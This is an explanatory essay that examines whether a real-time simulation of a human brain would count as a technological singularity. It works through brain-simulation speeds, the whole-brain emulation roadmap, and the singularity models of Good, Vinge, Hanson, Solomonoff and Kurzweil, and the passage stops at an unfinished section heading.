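# Would simulating a human brain in real time mark a singularity?

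## What is being claimed, and what do "brain simulation" and "real time" mean?

A brain simulation is a computer model of nerve cells and their connections that advances through time in small steps. Neuroscientists build such models, mostly of small pieces of brain, to test ideas about how the real organ works. "Singularity" is a contested term for a drastic break in history caused by technology, and most people who use it are thinking of machines more intelligent than humans. A popular idea is that the first real singularity will arrive when a computer simulates a human brain as fast as the brain itself runs.

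Few people put it that baldly, but looser versions are common, and a crop of them appeared in August 2013. That month RIKEN announced in *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013) that a Japanese and German team had simulated a network about 1% the size of the brain's on K, a supercomputer in Kobe. K took 40 minutes to work through one second of the network's activity. The team had modest aims. It connected the neurons at random and wanted to find the limits of its software and of the machine, not to learn anything new about the brain. (The run is now history: *CerebroSim*, a 2026 paper on a newer simulator, cites *CerebroSim* (2026) among its background a model with as many neurons as a whole human brain.)

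Ghose began *Supercomputer Takes 40 Minutes To Model 1 Second of Brain Activity*, a LiveScience report on the run, by saying that the singularity "still isn't quite here" because the simulation took 40 minutes. Readers would naturally infer that it will be here once simulating one second of brain activity takes one second. Young Master Smeet (2013), writing on a socialist discussion forum in *The Singularity Rises*, saw the same news as a step towards greater-than-human intelligence through simulated brains. In *Simulating 1 second of human brain activity takes 82,944 processors*, the blogger intuitivefred888 (2013) expected smartphones to match a human brain by the 2020s, after which the date of the singularity would be a matter of opinion.

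Some people define the singularity as simply the arrival of an AI equal to the human brain, according to TechRadar's *When will Singularity happen*. Neuroelectrics' *Singularity and neuroscience* (2014) defines it as the moment when AI overtakes the brain's computational power. In a forum poll, *Supercomputers and Artificial Intelligence Impact Survey 2020++*, the original poster concluded from a chart that a supercomputer would simulate a human brain in real time by 2020, then extended the trend to brains ten times "more complex" by 2030 and a hundred times by 2040.

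### How a computer steps a brain through time

A neuron is a nerve cell that holds a voltage across its outer membrane. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, the cell fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels to other neurons. A synapse is the contact point where one neuron's spike acts on the next. A neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has roughly 10,000 synapses. Some excite the receiving cell and others inhibit it. Learning depends on plasticity, the change in synapses' strength with use.

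Large simulations usually strip the neuron down to little more than its voltage. In the common "leaky integrate-and-fire" model, the voltage $V$ obeys

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

where $I$ is the current from arriving spikes, $R$ is the membrane's resistance and $\tau$ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to its resting value. If $V$ reaches the threshold, the model neuron spikes and its voltage resets.

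Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, simulated about 80,000 such neurons and 300 million synapses, a model of the cortex under one square millimetre of surface. They used NEST, the same open-source program that ran on K. In each step, the computer updates every neuron's voltage, then passes any new spikes between its processors and delivers them to their target neurons. Each spike adds to a target neuron's input according to the strength of the synapse. The model's clock then advances by 0.1 milliseconds and the cycle repeats, so one second of brain time takes 10,000 steps. Kurth and colleagues used a leak time of 10 milliseconds, which means that the voltage of a neuron with no input moves about 1% of the way back to rest at each step.

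This cycle has no step for memory, perception or thought. If a simulated network is to have any of these, they have to arise from its wiring, its synaptic strengths and the rules that change those strengths.

### Simulation and emulation

Whole brain emulation aims to get those details right for one particular brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes scanning a brain in detail, then building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom call a model an emulation if it has all the relevant properties of the system it copies, and a simulation if it has only some.

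They also give a stricter version. Suppose a system has a state $x$, receives inputs $I$ and produces outputs $O$:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A second system simulates the first if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if its update rule is also the same as $f$, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The brain probably can't be simulated or emulated in these strict senses, because its dynamics are plausibly chaotic and tiny initial differences would grow until the copy and the original diverged. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

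By the strict test, K's random network did not even simulate a brain, because there was no brain whose outputs it could match. Neuroscientists use "simulation" more loosely, for any model of neurons that a computer steps through time, whether or not it does what a brain does. Much of the confusion in the press reports comes from this looser use.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the gap with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent a memory, whereas an emulation of the writer would either recall the event or report having no memory of it. The diary contains far too little information to specify the brain that produced it.

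Zanichelli and colleagues define the "minimal brain emulation" end of their scale by a complete wiring diagram with verified synapses, diverse cell types, plasticity that includes the growth and pruning of connections, neurons modelled in several compartments, and the interacting chemical systems that adjust how whole circuits behave. A model with all these features is still only a candidate, and how faithfully it matches the original brain has to be measured separately. They class the human-scale simulations run so far as feasibility tests.

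Sandberg and Bostrom also define levels of success. A working model at the lower levels shows activity typical of a brain, such as deep sleep or wakefulness. At a higher level it has the full human range of behaviour and learning, and above that it keeps most of one individual's memories and skills. None of these levels specifies a speed. An emulation succeeds if it behaves as the original does, "possibly with a speed difference", so a faithful copy of a person would still be an emulation if it ran thousands of times too slowly, but a random network running at the brain's speed would not.

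### The real-time factor

Simulation researchers measure speed by the real-time factor, which Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, define as

$$q_{\text{RTF}} = \frac{T_{\text{wall}}}{T_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $T_{\text{wall}}$ is the time that passes on the clock in the machine room and $T_{\text{model}}$ is the stretch of brain time the model covers. K needed 40 minutes, or 2,400 seconds, for one second of model time, so its factor was 2,400. At that rate one simulated day would take more than six and a half years. A factor of 1 is real time, and a factor of 0.5 means the simulation runs twice as fast as the brain. (Researchers call this "sub-realtime", which sounds slower and means faster.)

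The simulation is slow because the computer has to divide the work of an enormous number of neurons, all working at once, among far fewer processors. This slows it down even though, as a brain researcher pointed out in The Conversation at the time, electronic parts switch much faster than neurons, which work on a scale of milliseconds.

The ratio doesn't indicate what the computer is simulating. The square-millimetre model of cortex first ran at a factor of 1 in 2019 and has since run twenty times faster, and no break in history followed. Passing a factor of 1 also changes nothing inside a model. Given the same starting state and inputs, the simulator computes the same spikes in the same order whether it takes an hour or a millisecond.

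Running in real time does change what the model can usefully connect to. A robot needs control signals that keep pace with its surroundings, which is why Kurth and colleagues call real time a criterion for robotics. They want even faster simulations for studying learning and development, which take hours or days in a living brain. Senk and colleagues describe the real-time barrier as "psychologically important" to the teams that raced to cross it, and that seems to describe its role in the popular claim too.

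### Three meanings of "brain speed"

People who compare computers with brains use "speed" for at least three quantities:

- a real-time factor of 1 for a simulation of a brain;
- a number of raw operations per second equal to some estimate for the brain;
- finishing mental tasks, such as proving a theorem or planning a journey, as quickly as a person does.

K shows how far apart the first two can be. Furber (2004), in *A real-time simulation of the human brain*, multiplied the brain's roughly 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 10<sup>4</sup> inputs each and by a firing rate of a few tens of spikes a second, to get around 10<sup>16</sup> signals crossing connections per second. K could perform about 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, according to io9's *This computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity*. By this crude count K was already in the brain's range, but it simulated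 only a hundredth of the network, 2,400 times slower than real time.

Part of the explanation is that handling one signal takes more than one operation. The computer also has to fetch synapses from memory and move spikes between processors. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the links between processors, rather than raw processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains. These bottlenecks are a reason to be wary of io9's reading of the 40 minutes as a measure of how far computers fall short of the brain's computational power. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses a different measure, the number of signals that travel along connections each second, which is closer to the communication a simulation needs.

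The third meaning, speed at a task, is separate from the real-time factor. A pocket calculator does long division faster than anyone alive without simulating any neurons. K's random network had no tasks to finish, so a better real-time factor would not have made it quicker at any. A forum post, *The first AI probably won't be very smart*, nevertheless treats the run as an AI that would think 2,400 times slower than a person. The post argues against an early intelligence explosion, a loop in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones, but it shares the enthusiasts' assumption that the real-time factor is a speed of thought. That assumption is reasonable for an emulation, where thinking would go on in the model at whatever pace the computer allowed, but there is no evidence that any simulation run so far has involved thought.

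### The steps between equal speed and a singularity

Spelled out, the claim needs four steps:

1. A computer runs a model of a human brain at a real-time factor of 1.
2. The model has a mind equal to a human one.
3. Minds greater than human ones follow.
4. Those minds build greater minds still, and growth runs away.

The popular versions tend to jump from the first step to the last. The ExtremeTech article that intuitivefred888 reposted qualifies the second step with a "perhaps", suggesting that a simulation at least as complex as a human brain might be all that artificial intelligence needs. Complexity is a weak guide to intelligence. One poster in the forum thread *Computer Singularity by 2045?* objected that some animals with big brains do not act very intelligently, while some with smaller brains behave in very complex ways. In Young Master Smeet's thread, LBird doubted that simulating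 a brain amounts to producing consciousness, and argued that intelligence comes from societies more than from single brains, so a child raised without human contact might never develop it.

Sandberg and Bostrom partly answer this by arguing that nobody needs to understand how intelligence arises if the model has the right low-level parts and local rules, because the behaviour will then emerge by itself. This supports the second step for a faithful emulation, if one is possible, but not for a network with the right number of neurons and the wrong connections.

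The usual argument for the third step is that a machine that can reach human intelligence can also exceed it, a claim that *Can We Build a Human Brain Into a Microchip?* attributes to the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. This may well be true, but it doesn't explain how or how soon that would happen. Running the same mind faster, running many copies of it and designing a better mind are different projects, and only the first follows at all directly from improvements in the real-time factor.

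The fourth step has the least argument behind it in these popular accounts. Neuroelectrics says the new AI "will be able to build even more powerful AI", and Young Master Smeet mentions a very rapid evolution of brain simulations, but neither explains why each round of improvement should be easier than the last. People who use "singularity" in the sense TechRadar reports don't need the last two steps, because for them a machine equal to the brain already is the singularity. But they need some other reason to expect a break in history on the day it arrives.

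## What have writers other than Kurzweil meant by a singularity?

Whether a brain simulation with a real-time factor of 1 would count as a singularity depends on whose definition one uses. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) found nine meanings in the literature, including technology that keeps speeding up, the arrival of superhuman intelligence, and progress that becomes infinite on a definite date. Another meaning, nearly the reverse of the others, is the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. Many writers combine several meanings, and some critics would rather drop the word.

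In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky reduced the variety to three schools of thought, each with a modest claim and a strong one:

- The accelerating change school holds that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, which allow fairly precise predictions of when new technologies will arrive. Kurzweil belongs here.
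- The event horizon school, named after the boundary around a black hole from which no light escapes, holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future differ in kind from the past. The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future.
- The intelligence explosion school holds that smarter minds will be better at making minds smarter still. The strong claim is that this loop runs away and produces minds vastly more powerful than human ones before it reaches physical limits.

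Yudkowsky points out that the schools' modest claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. If someone extends today's trend in computing power to 2099, well past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, the event horizon school would say that no one can predict that far, and the intelligence explosion school would say the prediction is far too slow. Evidence that computers are improving on schedule, such as a falling real-time factor, therefore gives little support to those two schools.

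### Von Neumann's remark and the mathematical sense

The earliest well-known use of "singularity" for technology is second-hand. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of the mathematician, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology was speeding up and changing the way people live. Ulam wrote that these changes seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The one-sentence remark mentions neither intelligent machines nor a date. A brain simulation would be a singularity in this sense only if it radically changed human life, and reaching a real-time factor of 1 would not do that by itself.

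Von Neumann and Ulam would have known the word from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, for example by going to infinity. Near an "essential" singularity, a function doesn't approach any single value, not even infinity, but Ulam doesn't explain whether he meant the word in this technical sense. A growing quantity can go to infinity at a definite date only if its growth speeds up enough as it gets larger.

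Let $x$ be the quantity, $x_0$ its value at the start and $k$ a positive constant. If growth is proportional to size, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = kx \quad\Rightarrow\quad x(t) = x_0 e^{kt}$$

This is exponential growth. The quantity doubles at regular intervals and is finite at every date, however far ahead. If growth is instead proportional to the square of the size, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = kx^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x(t) = \frac{x_0}{1 - k x_0 t}$$

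and the denominator reaches zero at $t = 1/(k x_0)$. At that date $x$ is infinite, which mathematicians call a finite-time blow-up. The two laws look alike at first. With $x_0 = 1$ and $k = 0.1$ per year, they give:

| Years elapsed | Growth proportional to size | Growth proportional to size squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 8.75 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite |

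In the right-hand column each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years.

Sandberg writes the general law as $dx/dt = g x^{\varphi}$, which blows up if and only if $\varphi$ is greater than 1. If $\varphi$ is only slightly greater, the blow-up can be a long way off. With $g = 0.1$ and $x_0 = 1$, it comes after 1,000 years when $\varphi = 1.01$, compared with ten years when $\varphi = 2$. Growth can also be faster than exponential without blowing up. One of the models in Sandberg's survey, from the roboticist Hans Moravec, has $dx/dt = (1 + \log x)\,x$. Starting from 1, it gives $x = \exp(e^t - 1)$, which soon becomes enormous but is always finite. Squaring the logarithm changes the solution to $x = \exp(\tan t)$, which becomes infinite at $t = \pi/2$. It would be hard to tell such laws apart from a graph of past data.

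Human population is the famous worked case. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, announced that population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it went on growing as it had for two thousand years. The curve behind such forecasts is

$$N(t) = \frac{C}{T - t}$$

where $N$ is population, $C$ a constant and $T$ the date of the blow-up. It is the solution of the square law with $k = 1/C$. A model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg also covers, suggests why population might have followed it. More people have more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and the two effects together make population growth proportional to population squared.

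The date has passed without the predicted singularity. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* uses data up to 2023 and still finds a period of hyperbolic growth beginning around 1700, which extrapolates to an infinite population in 2030. But Sandberg notes that population stopped fitting the curve around 1970. Kremer's loop depended on people having more children as output rose, and they increasingly had smaller families instead.

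A formula usually stops applying where its value goes to infinity, as Sandberg says of the singularities in theories of gravity. A model can describe growth well for centuries and still fail near the date when it predicts infinity. Even exponential growth must eventually end if it needs matter or energy, because the volume of space that anything can reach grows only with the cube of time.

Of Sandberg's nine meanings, only "infinite progress" requires an actual infinity, and he thinks that "few, if any" people find it plausible. Pointing out that nothing physical becomes infinite therefore doesn't refute the other eight. A real blow-up requires feedback whose $\varphi$ stays above 1 throughout. A real-time factor of 1 is irrelevant to that condition, because it describes the speed of one computation, not how that speed affects later progress.

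### Hanson's jumps in the growth rate

The economist Robin Hanson uses the word for a change that can be measured in economic statistics. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he defined a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", followed by uneven and very rapid change. He thinks this has happened at least twice. In his account, growth was steady and exponential for most of history, but twice it switched to a far higher rate in less time than the old economy took to double.

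| Era | What doubled | Doubling time | Speed-up on the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | human population | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | farming population, then output | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | world output | about 15 years | about 60 times |
| Next era, if the pattern holds | world output | a week to a month | 60 to 250 times |

The last row doesn't quite follow from the one above it. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives roughly three weeks to three months. Sandberg reports a doubling time of 6.3 years for the industrial era from an earlier paper of Hanson's. Using that instead gives about nine days to five and a half weeks, which fits Hanson's figure better. Either range would be extraordinary, so the difference hardly matters for the general idea.

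Hanson more or less admits that the evidence is thin. He has only two past transitions to work from, and his account of the older one relies on guesses about how many people lived in the Stone Age. He also suggests that the number of doublings per era might be similar (nine for hunting, seven for farming, ten so far for industry), which would make a new transition overdue, but three numbers are weak support for that conclusion.

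In Hanson's account, growth within each era is exponential and doesn't reach infinity in a finite time. He sees little sign in the data for 1950 to 2003 that growth was accelerating, so he fits awkwardly into Yudkowsky's accelerating change school. Sandberg calls the model unique in implying several past singularities. By Hanson's definition, brain simulation could bring at best the third singularity, because farming and industry were the first two.

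Another jump would require an innovation that relieves the shortage of human time and attention throughout the economy. Hanson argues that machines merely as capable as people would be enough if they were cheap to copy, and he considers whole brain emulation the most likely way to get them within a century. His definition is the most favourable to the popular claim because it doesn't require superhuman intelligence. But whether an emulation meets it depends on the price of an hour of mental work. Hanson supposes that the first such machine might cost many billions of dollars, and at that price one emulation running in real time would add a single, very expensive worker to the world economy. A slower emulation would do more for growth if an hour of its thinking cost less than an hour of a person's.

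### Good's intelligence explosion

Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could set it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow. The most quoted version of this idea is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. According to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post that reprints the key passage, he wrote its first draft in 1963 after giving talks on the subject.

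Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

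The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably". A machine that can design a better machine may still find each improvement harder than the last. If every generation gains half as much as the one before, the total gain approaches a limit (1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 2) and there is no explosion. Yudkowsky's strong claim adds the missing condition, by analogy with a nuclear chain reaction, that each improvement must trigger on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, one improvement leads on average to ten in total, counting itself, before the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the process can continue until it reaches physical limits. Good gives no reason to think the average is above 1. In 2009 Sandberg still found a "notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur, and considered this perhaps the most important gap in the subject.

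Neither version of the argument requires infinity. If every generation takes equally long, even a chain reaction above the threshold grows only exponentially. If the generations get shorter, infinitely many can fit into a finite time, but only if they shorten fast enough. Generations of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year, and so on, all fit into two years. Generations of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, don't fit into any finite time, because their total length grows without limit.

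Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and he thought that designing it would require a better understanding of the brain, human thought, or both. He guessed that computers would send pulses about a million times faster than the brain does, but still thought it fairly probable that the machine would need to be "ultraparallel", with a great many parts working at once.

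A real-time factor of 1 does not meet the 1965 definition. A perfect emulation of one person at normal speed would equal that person, while Good's machine has to far surpass everyone at everything. The 1959 wording requires less, and an emulation of a talented chip designer might meet it, but so does the original designer. People like that have been designing better computers for decades, with the help of the computers they designed earlier, without setting off the kind of explosion Good described. One more of them, working at the usual pace, would not obviously change that.

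What might change it is a growing crowd of them. Sandberg describes a model from 1985 by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, which starts its clock at the moment when machines become roughly equal to people. Let $C$ be the effective size of the computer science community, humans and machines together, with the human part fixed at 1. Let $x$ be the computing power that a dollar buys, and $R$ the rate of spending on AI. Then

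$$\frac{dC}{dt} = R\,x, \qquad \frac{1}{x}\frac{dx}{dt} = A\,C$$

Money buys machine researchers, and a larger research community makes the price of computing power fall faster, so the next dollar buys more researchers. When the two equations are combined, the growth of $C$ depends on $C^2$, and $C$ becomes infinite in a finite time.

Solomonoff's date for the singularity depends heavily on spending. Suppose that computing power per dollar doubles every four years when only humans are working on it. If the initial spending adds machines equal to the whole human community each year ($R = 1$), the blow-up comes after about four and a half years. At a tenth of that spending it takes about eleven years, and at a hundredth about 21. So in this model parity with humans only starts the process that leads to the singularity. The process also needs machines that do original research, a steady budget,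 and research that keeps producing gains at the same rate, none of which is guaranteed by a real-time factor of 1.

### Vinge's horizon and Szabo's objection

Yudkowsky traces the original meaning of the term to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) described the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". It would happen because of the creation of minds greater than human ones, which could be computers, networks that "wake up", people closely linked to machines, or people enhanced through biology. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

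Vinge quotes both Ulam and Good and explains how his view differs. He thinks von Neumann was still talking about normal progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity, and without it people would merely have more technical riches than they could absorb. He thinks Good understood the runaway growth in machine intelligence but missed its most disturbing consequence, that a superintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

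Vinge's essay draws on more than one school, combining the loss of our ability to predict the future with Good's feedback loop, in which progress creates "still more intelligent entities" on ever shorter timescales. Vinge calls the result an exponential runaway. He gives no equations, and as with Good's loop, shorter steps alone don't imply infinite growth in a finite time.

Vinge says more than the other writers about the moment when computers match the brain. He thought it was probably foolish to expect human-equivalent machines before hardware was as powerful as a brain. He also expected the software to take many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only once hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. He therefore treated matching the brain's power as a milestone on the way to a singularity. He described one future in which hardware becomes very powerful but no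 machine ever becomes self-aware and no singularity comes.

Vinge gives the popular claim some support in the case of a working emulation, as opposed to hardware alone. Like Kurzweil, he thought that people who could match human intelligence in a machine could also exceed it. He expected them to do so "shortly thereafter", but offered hardly any argument for the timing. But his condition for a singularity is superhumanity, which a human-level mind running at human speed doesn't meet. It would have to run much faster to reach even what he calls "weak superhumanity".

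The computer scientist Nick Szabo objects that an unpredictable future is nothing new. If a singularity is a point past which people cannot predict, then the stock market and much of the weather are continual singularities. Futurists have a poor record of prediction, and Sandberg similarly observes that experts are usually weak at long-term forecasting even without a singularity.

A good reply is that people know a lot about things they cannot predict exactly. Nobody knows next year's share prices, but investors have a fair idea of the average return and how much prices swing. Climate scientists disagree about future warming by only a few degrees. Vinge claims that nobody today can give even such rough ranges for the world after the singularity, or say whether there will be any people, or whether the economy will stagnate or grow a millionfold.

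This reply keeps the definition from being trivial, but it requires Vinge's defenders to make a much stronger claim, which greater intelligence alone doesn't establish. Yudkowsky illustrates the stronger claim with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. He points out that to know where it would move, you would have to play as well as it did. Yet even a weak player can predict quite confidently that Deep Blue will win. If we know what a superior mind is trying to do, we may still be able to predict a good deal.

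Emulations are especially poor candidates for an event horizon, because an emulation of someone you know, running in real time, would be about as predictable as that person. Hanson's article forecasts wages, interest rates and the legal status of emulated workers. His forecasts may well be wrong, but he applies ordinary economic models to a world full of copied human minds, and such models are supposed to fail at Vinge's singularity.

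### People who say it has begun

In the past two years, several prominent people in technology have described the singularity as something happening now. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was already past the event horizon. In July 2026 he said that the singularity had arrived, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Mullick (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’ era*, found experts divided over whether AI had reached that threshold. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, dated the start of the singularity to 1 January 2026. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was a little more cautious and placed humanity in the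 "foothills" of the singularity.

In July Altman also described progress as one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point. This is the language of accelerating change, although "event horizon" comes from a rival school. His description is also very hard to test, because an exponential curve looks the same everywhere apart from its scale. No part of it is more "the singularity" than any other unless the speaker names a level that matters. The Collisons gave a date, which suggests a level but doesn't identify it.

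On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). This conflicts with his July claim that humanity had already entered it, unless he had changed what he meant by the word, and his remarks on the podcast suggest that he had. He talked about models much smarter than people, whose abilities are hard to grasp intuitively, which is close to Vinge's meaning. He also talked about "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which AI improves itself without human input, which is Good's loop. In both senses, humanity could be near the singularity but not yet in it. Sanders adds that the term has no agreed measurable threshold.

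Altman was talking about AI models on the podcast, not simulated brains, so a real-time factor would be irrelevant to anything he described. He said governments will need to limit how much more intelligent than people AI may become, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". Such a policy would mean stopping short of the event horizon. Vinge had argued in 1993 that no law could do this, because every advance in automation gives its owner such an advantage that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

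## Where does matching the brain fall in Kurzweil's account?

Ray Kurzweil is probably the best-known advocate of the singularity, and in his account machines match the human brain well before it begins. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he defines the singularity as a future period when technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". In a set of questions and answers about the book, he says that machines will first match human intelligence and then soar past it. He calls this "just the precursor" to the singularity, which comes when machines redesign themselves so quickly that people with unenhanced brains can't follow.

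His 2005 timetable has several dates for matching the brain, depending on what does the matching:

| Date | Kurzweil's forecast in 2005 |
|---|---|
| about 2010 | supercomputers have the raw capacity of one brain |
| about 2020 | $1,000 buys the raw capacity of one brain |
| mid-2020s | scientists have working models of the whole brain |
| 2029 | a computer passes the Turing test, so that people can't tell its conversation from a person's |
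| early 2030s | each year's new computers have the raw capacity of all human brains together |
| 2045 | the singularity |

In Kurzweil's account, a supercomputer has the capacity of a human brain 35 years before the singularity, and machines as intelligent as people arrive 16 years before it.

### Why 2045?

Kurzweil writes that computing in the early 2030s "will not represent the Singularity", because it won't yet have expanded human intelligence profoundly. AI Impacts reconstructed the calculation behind his later date for the Singularity in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.

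In the early 2030s, on Kurzweil's projections, $1,000 buys at least 10<sup>17</sup> calculations per second, and the world spends $1 trillion a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. He takes a human brain to perform 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second and rounds the population up to ten billion. The year's new computers and the whole of humanity then come out equal:

$$10^{9} \times 10^{17} = 10^{26}, \qquad 10^{10} \times 10^{16} = 10^{26}$$

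Kurzweil projects that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second. A trillion dollars will then buy 10<sup>35</sup>, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He chose 2045 because of this billionfold expansion.

Kurzweil needs a threshold such as matching the brain because an exponential curve has no such point of its own. He accepts that growth rates will remain finite, and the position of the "knee of the curve" he writes about depends on how the axes are scaled.

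AI Impacts could find no explanation of why the threshold should be a billion. If the computer industry adds the equivalent of all humanity every year in the early 2030s, that could easily transform human life. The billion might instead mark the latest point by which something drastic should have happened. This objection slightly supports the popular claim, since it suggests that Kurzweil's singularity could come sooner than he says. But even the earlier date involves ten billion brains' worth of computing a year, rather than one simulated brain.

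The 2045 date also depends on progress in computing accelerating for decades. Getting from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> takes about 30 doublings, and Kurzweil allows roughly 13 years for them, or about five months each. At one doubling a year, the rate he gives for information technology in 2005, the same growth would take 30 years. He expects the doubling time to shrink because cheaper computing attracts more investment.

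Kurzweil's date for the singularity depends little on his estimate of the computing power needed to simulate a brain. He calculated that if the estimate were a thousand times too low, the singularity would come only about eight years later. The delay would be about 15 years if the estimate were a million times too low, and about 21 years if it were a billion times too low.

Kurzweil published a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in 2024. Its publisher still credits him with forecasting human-level computers by 2029, and the date of the singularity is still 2045. Smith, a blogger at The Times of Israel, quotes the passage in which Kurzweil gives "the core of my definition", that human minds will run partly on hardware "millions of times faster than biological tissue" and their intelligence will grow "millions-fold". In 2005 Kurzweil had written of an expansion by a factor of trillions. The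 two figures may not be comparable, since the new one could describe a single mind and the old one a whole civilisation. The new wording gives more prominence to speed, but a mind millions of times faster than a brain would have a real-time factor below one millionth, whereas a simulation with a factor of 1 only matches the brain's speed.

### How Kurzweil arrives at 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>19</sup>

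Kurzweil's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second comes from asking how much computing it takes to do the job of one part of the brain, then scaling up. He used three cases:

- **The retina.** The retina's image-processing layer detects edges and movements about ten million times a second. Hans Moravec, drawing on his work in robot vision, allowed 100 computer instructions per detection, or 10<sup>9</sup> a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that layer's neurons, which gives roughly 10<sup>14</sup>.
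- **Hearing.** Lloyd Watts, who builds software models of the auditory system, estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10<sup>11</sup> calculations per second. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain again comes to about 10<sup>14</sup>.
- **The cerebellum.** Researchers at the University of Texas needed about 10<sup>8</sup> calculations per second to reproduce the function of 10,000 neurons in this region at the back of the brain. That is 10<sup>4</sup> per neuron, or 10<sup>15</sup> for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons.

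Kurzweil then chose 10<sup>16</sup> to be on the safe side. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he had earlier put the brain at 20 million billion calculations per second, or 2 × 10<sup>16</sup>. He takes the agreement between the three cases as a sign that the method works. I think it is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three depend on the assumption that the rest of the brain does about as much computing, per gram or per neuron, as the part someone has managed to imitate.

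A machine with this capacity might have the abilities of a person without containing any simulated neurons. To "upload" a particular person, with their memories and personality, Kurzweil thinks that the computer may have to model individual neurons and parts of neurons. He multiplies 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 10<sup>3</sup> connections each, and allows each connection to act every five milliseconds, or 200 times a second. Each of these events then takes about 1,000 calculations, because the receiving neuron does more than add up its inputs:

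$$10^{11} \times 10^{3} \times 200 \times 10^{3} \approx 10^{19}$$

This figure bears on whole brain emulation, whereas the 10<sup>16</sup> behind his timetable is for imitating what the brain's regions do, by whatever method needs the least computation. In the questions and answers, the interviewer suggests that people will "just copy a human brain into a supercomputer". Kurzweil prefers to say that scientists will come to understand the brain's methods and add them to AI's toolkit. So his path to the singularity depends on brain research, but doesn't require anybody to simulate a whole human brain at any speed.

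In Kurzweil's account, copying a brain needs 1,000 times as much processing as imitating one, and 100,000 times as much memory. He guesses that a person knows about 10<sup>7</sup> chunks of knowledge, such as faces and chess positions, at about 10<sup>6</sup> bits each. That makes 10<sup>13</sup> bits, a little over one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Copying the brain means recording the state of 10<sup>14</sup> connections at 10<sup>4</sup> bits each, which takes 10<sup>18</sup> bits, or 125,000 terabytes.

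### Carlsmith and AI Impacts

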